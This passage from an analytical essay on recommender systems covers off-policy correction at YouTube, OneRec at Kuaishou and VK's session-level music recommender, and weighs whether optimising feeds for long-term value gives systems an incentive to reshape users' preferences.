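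A third obstacle is that most logs come from older policies, which may never have tried the profitable strategy. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten items that bring rewards of 1 to 10. The old policy favours the worst items, choosing the item with reward 1 ten times as often as the item with reward 10. A new policy trained on its logs without a correction chooses each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy chose it. It therefore chooses the best item with a probability of only 10/220, or about 4.5%.

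The correction is to weight each logged choice by

probability under the new policy / probability under the old policy

With this correction, the new policy learns to always choose the best item. But over a sequence of choices, the ratios multiply. If the new policy is ten times as likely as the old one to make each of five choices, the weight is 100,000, and one user's history can dominate training. YouTube therefore kept only the ratio for the current choice and capped it at about 20. When researchers raised the cap to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%.

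Ignoring the later ratios makes training more stable, but the estimated future reward then depends on what the old policy did next. Training can therefore undervalue the first showing of B in the three-visit example, as a long supervised label did when the old recommender seldom showed B.

Platforms also can't explore freely. On YouTube, Chen and colleagues sampled from videos that the policy already ranked highly, because some videos chosen entirely at random would be inappropriate. When they served and trained a model this way for 5% of users, watch time in that group rose by 0.07%. A system that explores this way is less likely to find a strategy that begins with recommendations its current users would dislike.

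Finally, there are too many possible actions to try them all. A page of three videos chosen from 20 has 1,140 combinations, ignoring order. In a simulation with this many, learning a separate value for each combination took about six times as long as using SlateQ, which learns a value for each video. A real home page has far more combinations.

### Which obstacles are shrinking?

Recent systems have reduced the last two obstacles. OneRec replaces a single choice among billions of videos with three choices of a token, each from a list of 8,192 in one version. Once OneRec was handling a quarter of requests, Kuaishou could also train OneRec's successor on users' responses to OneRec's recommendations. Including these responses increased the gain in time spent in the main app from 0.165% to 0.227% and changed a small fall in likes to a 2.9% rise, compared with training only on the older system's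 records. Facebook's notification policy also improved as it learned from its own decisions.

Matveev and colleagues, who work at the Russian company VK, tried to correct for longer sequences of choices. Their music recommender maximises reward over a session, with a discount factor of 0.9. A like is worth 1 and listening to a whole track is worth 0.1. In tests on recorded data, not live users, keeping the ratios for several later choices gave a higher estimated reward than keeping only the ratio for the current choice.

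They also trained a model of how listeners respond, which Chen and colleagues had considered impractical in 2018. When choosing a track, the recommender can simulate the listener's response to each option and what might follow, then pick the option with the highest predicted total reward. More computation raised the predicted reward without further training of the policy. Adding a planner when serving recommendations could therefore give a long horizon to a recommender whose policy had only learned to predict the next click. In that case, we couldn't judge the recommender's incentives from the policy's training alone. But the higher rewards in this test were the model's predictions, so some of the gain may reflect its errors.

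Slow changes in preference remain noisy despite these advances. If Kuaishou rewarded OneRec for return visits, for example, that reward would be as noisy and delayed as the retention policy's. But according to the technical report, an objective can be added by changing the reward, so OneRec's short horizon seems to be more a design choice than a limit of the method.

### Should feeds optimise for long-term value?

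Many reformers want platforms to look further ahead. *Better Feeds*, whose expert group included Narayanan, Stray and Iyer, recommends designing feeds for "long-term user value". It defines this as outcomes that fit what people want on reflection and for their future, rather than what they do on impulse. Impulses can be misleading. For example, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that posts close to breaking Facebook's rules get more engagement even when people say afterwards that they don't like them.

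We can largely reconcile the proposal with the argument that rewarding later outcomes also rewards changing people to produce them if we separate what a reward measures from how far ahead it reaches. A platform could survey users about whether a post was worth their time, train a ranker to predict the answers, and show the posts with the best predictions. This would serve long-term value better than ranking by clicks if the answers match what people want on reflection. The ranker would still be myopic because it would get no credit for making users answer differently next month, although immediate influence and drift would remain possible.

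Kuaishou's retention policy optimises over many sessions, but the retention part of its reward is highest when someone reopens the app straight after closing it, whether they return because they enjoy it or because they can't stop. The Knight-Georgetown Institute lists long-term retention among the clearer signals of what users want. But it also lists compulsive use among the possible harms of recommenders, and gives TikTok's focus on retention and time spent as an example of maximising engagement. Retention may be better evidence of value than a click, but maximising it alone is risky.

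Asking users better questions doesn't make a long horizon safe either. Suppose someone wants to learn Spanish and says that half of the language videos they see are worth their time. After weeks of celebrity gossip, they lose interest in Spanish and approve of 80% of the gossip videos. A system that maximised approval over a year would have an incentive to cause this change. The institute's definition doesn't specify whether the person's original aspirations or their later ones should count. Rewarding the system only for serving the original goal would remove its incentive to replace that goal. But it would also penalise the system for adapting when people change their goals for their own reasons, as scoring items by initial tastes would.

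Designers can also discourage particular outcomes directly. Without extra filtering, OneRec showed many more videos from content farms, which mostly repackage other people's clips. Kuaishou reduced the reward for these videos once they exceeded a chosen share of recommendations, which cut their exposure by 9.59% while watch time and time in the app stayed stable. This worked without a longer horizon because the company already knew which videos to show less often. Unwanted changes in taste are harder to penalise because the platform first has to measure them.

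The institute has proposed long-term experiments in which platforms would exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let independent auditors check them. If platforms also asked exempt and non-exempt users about their interests and goals at the start and end, the experiments could show whether a year of changes to the feed had altered what people want. A company that chose designs based on the results would create an outer loop with a one-year horizon, but one comparison a year would give it far less information than the thousands of shorter tests it already runs.
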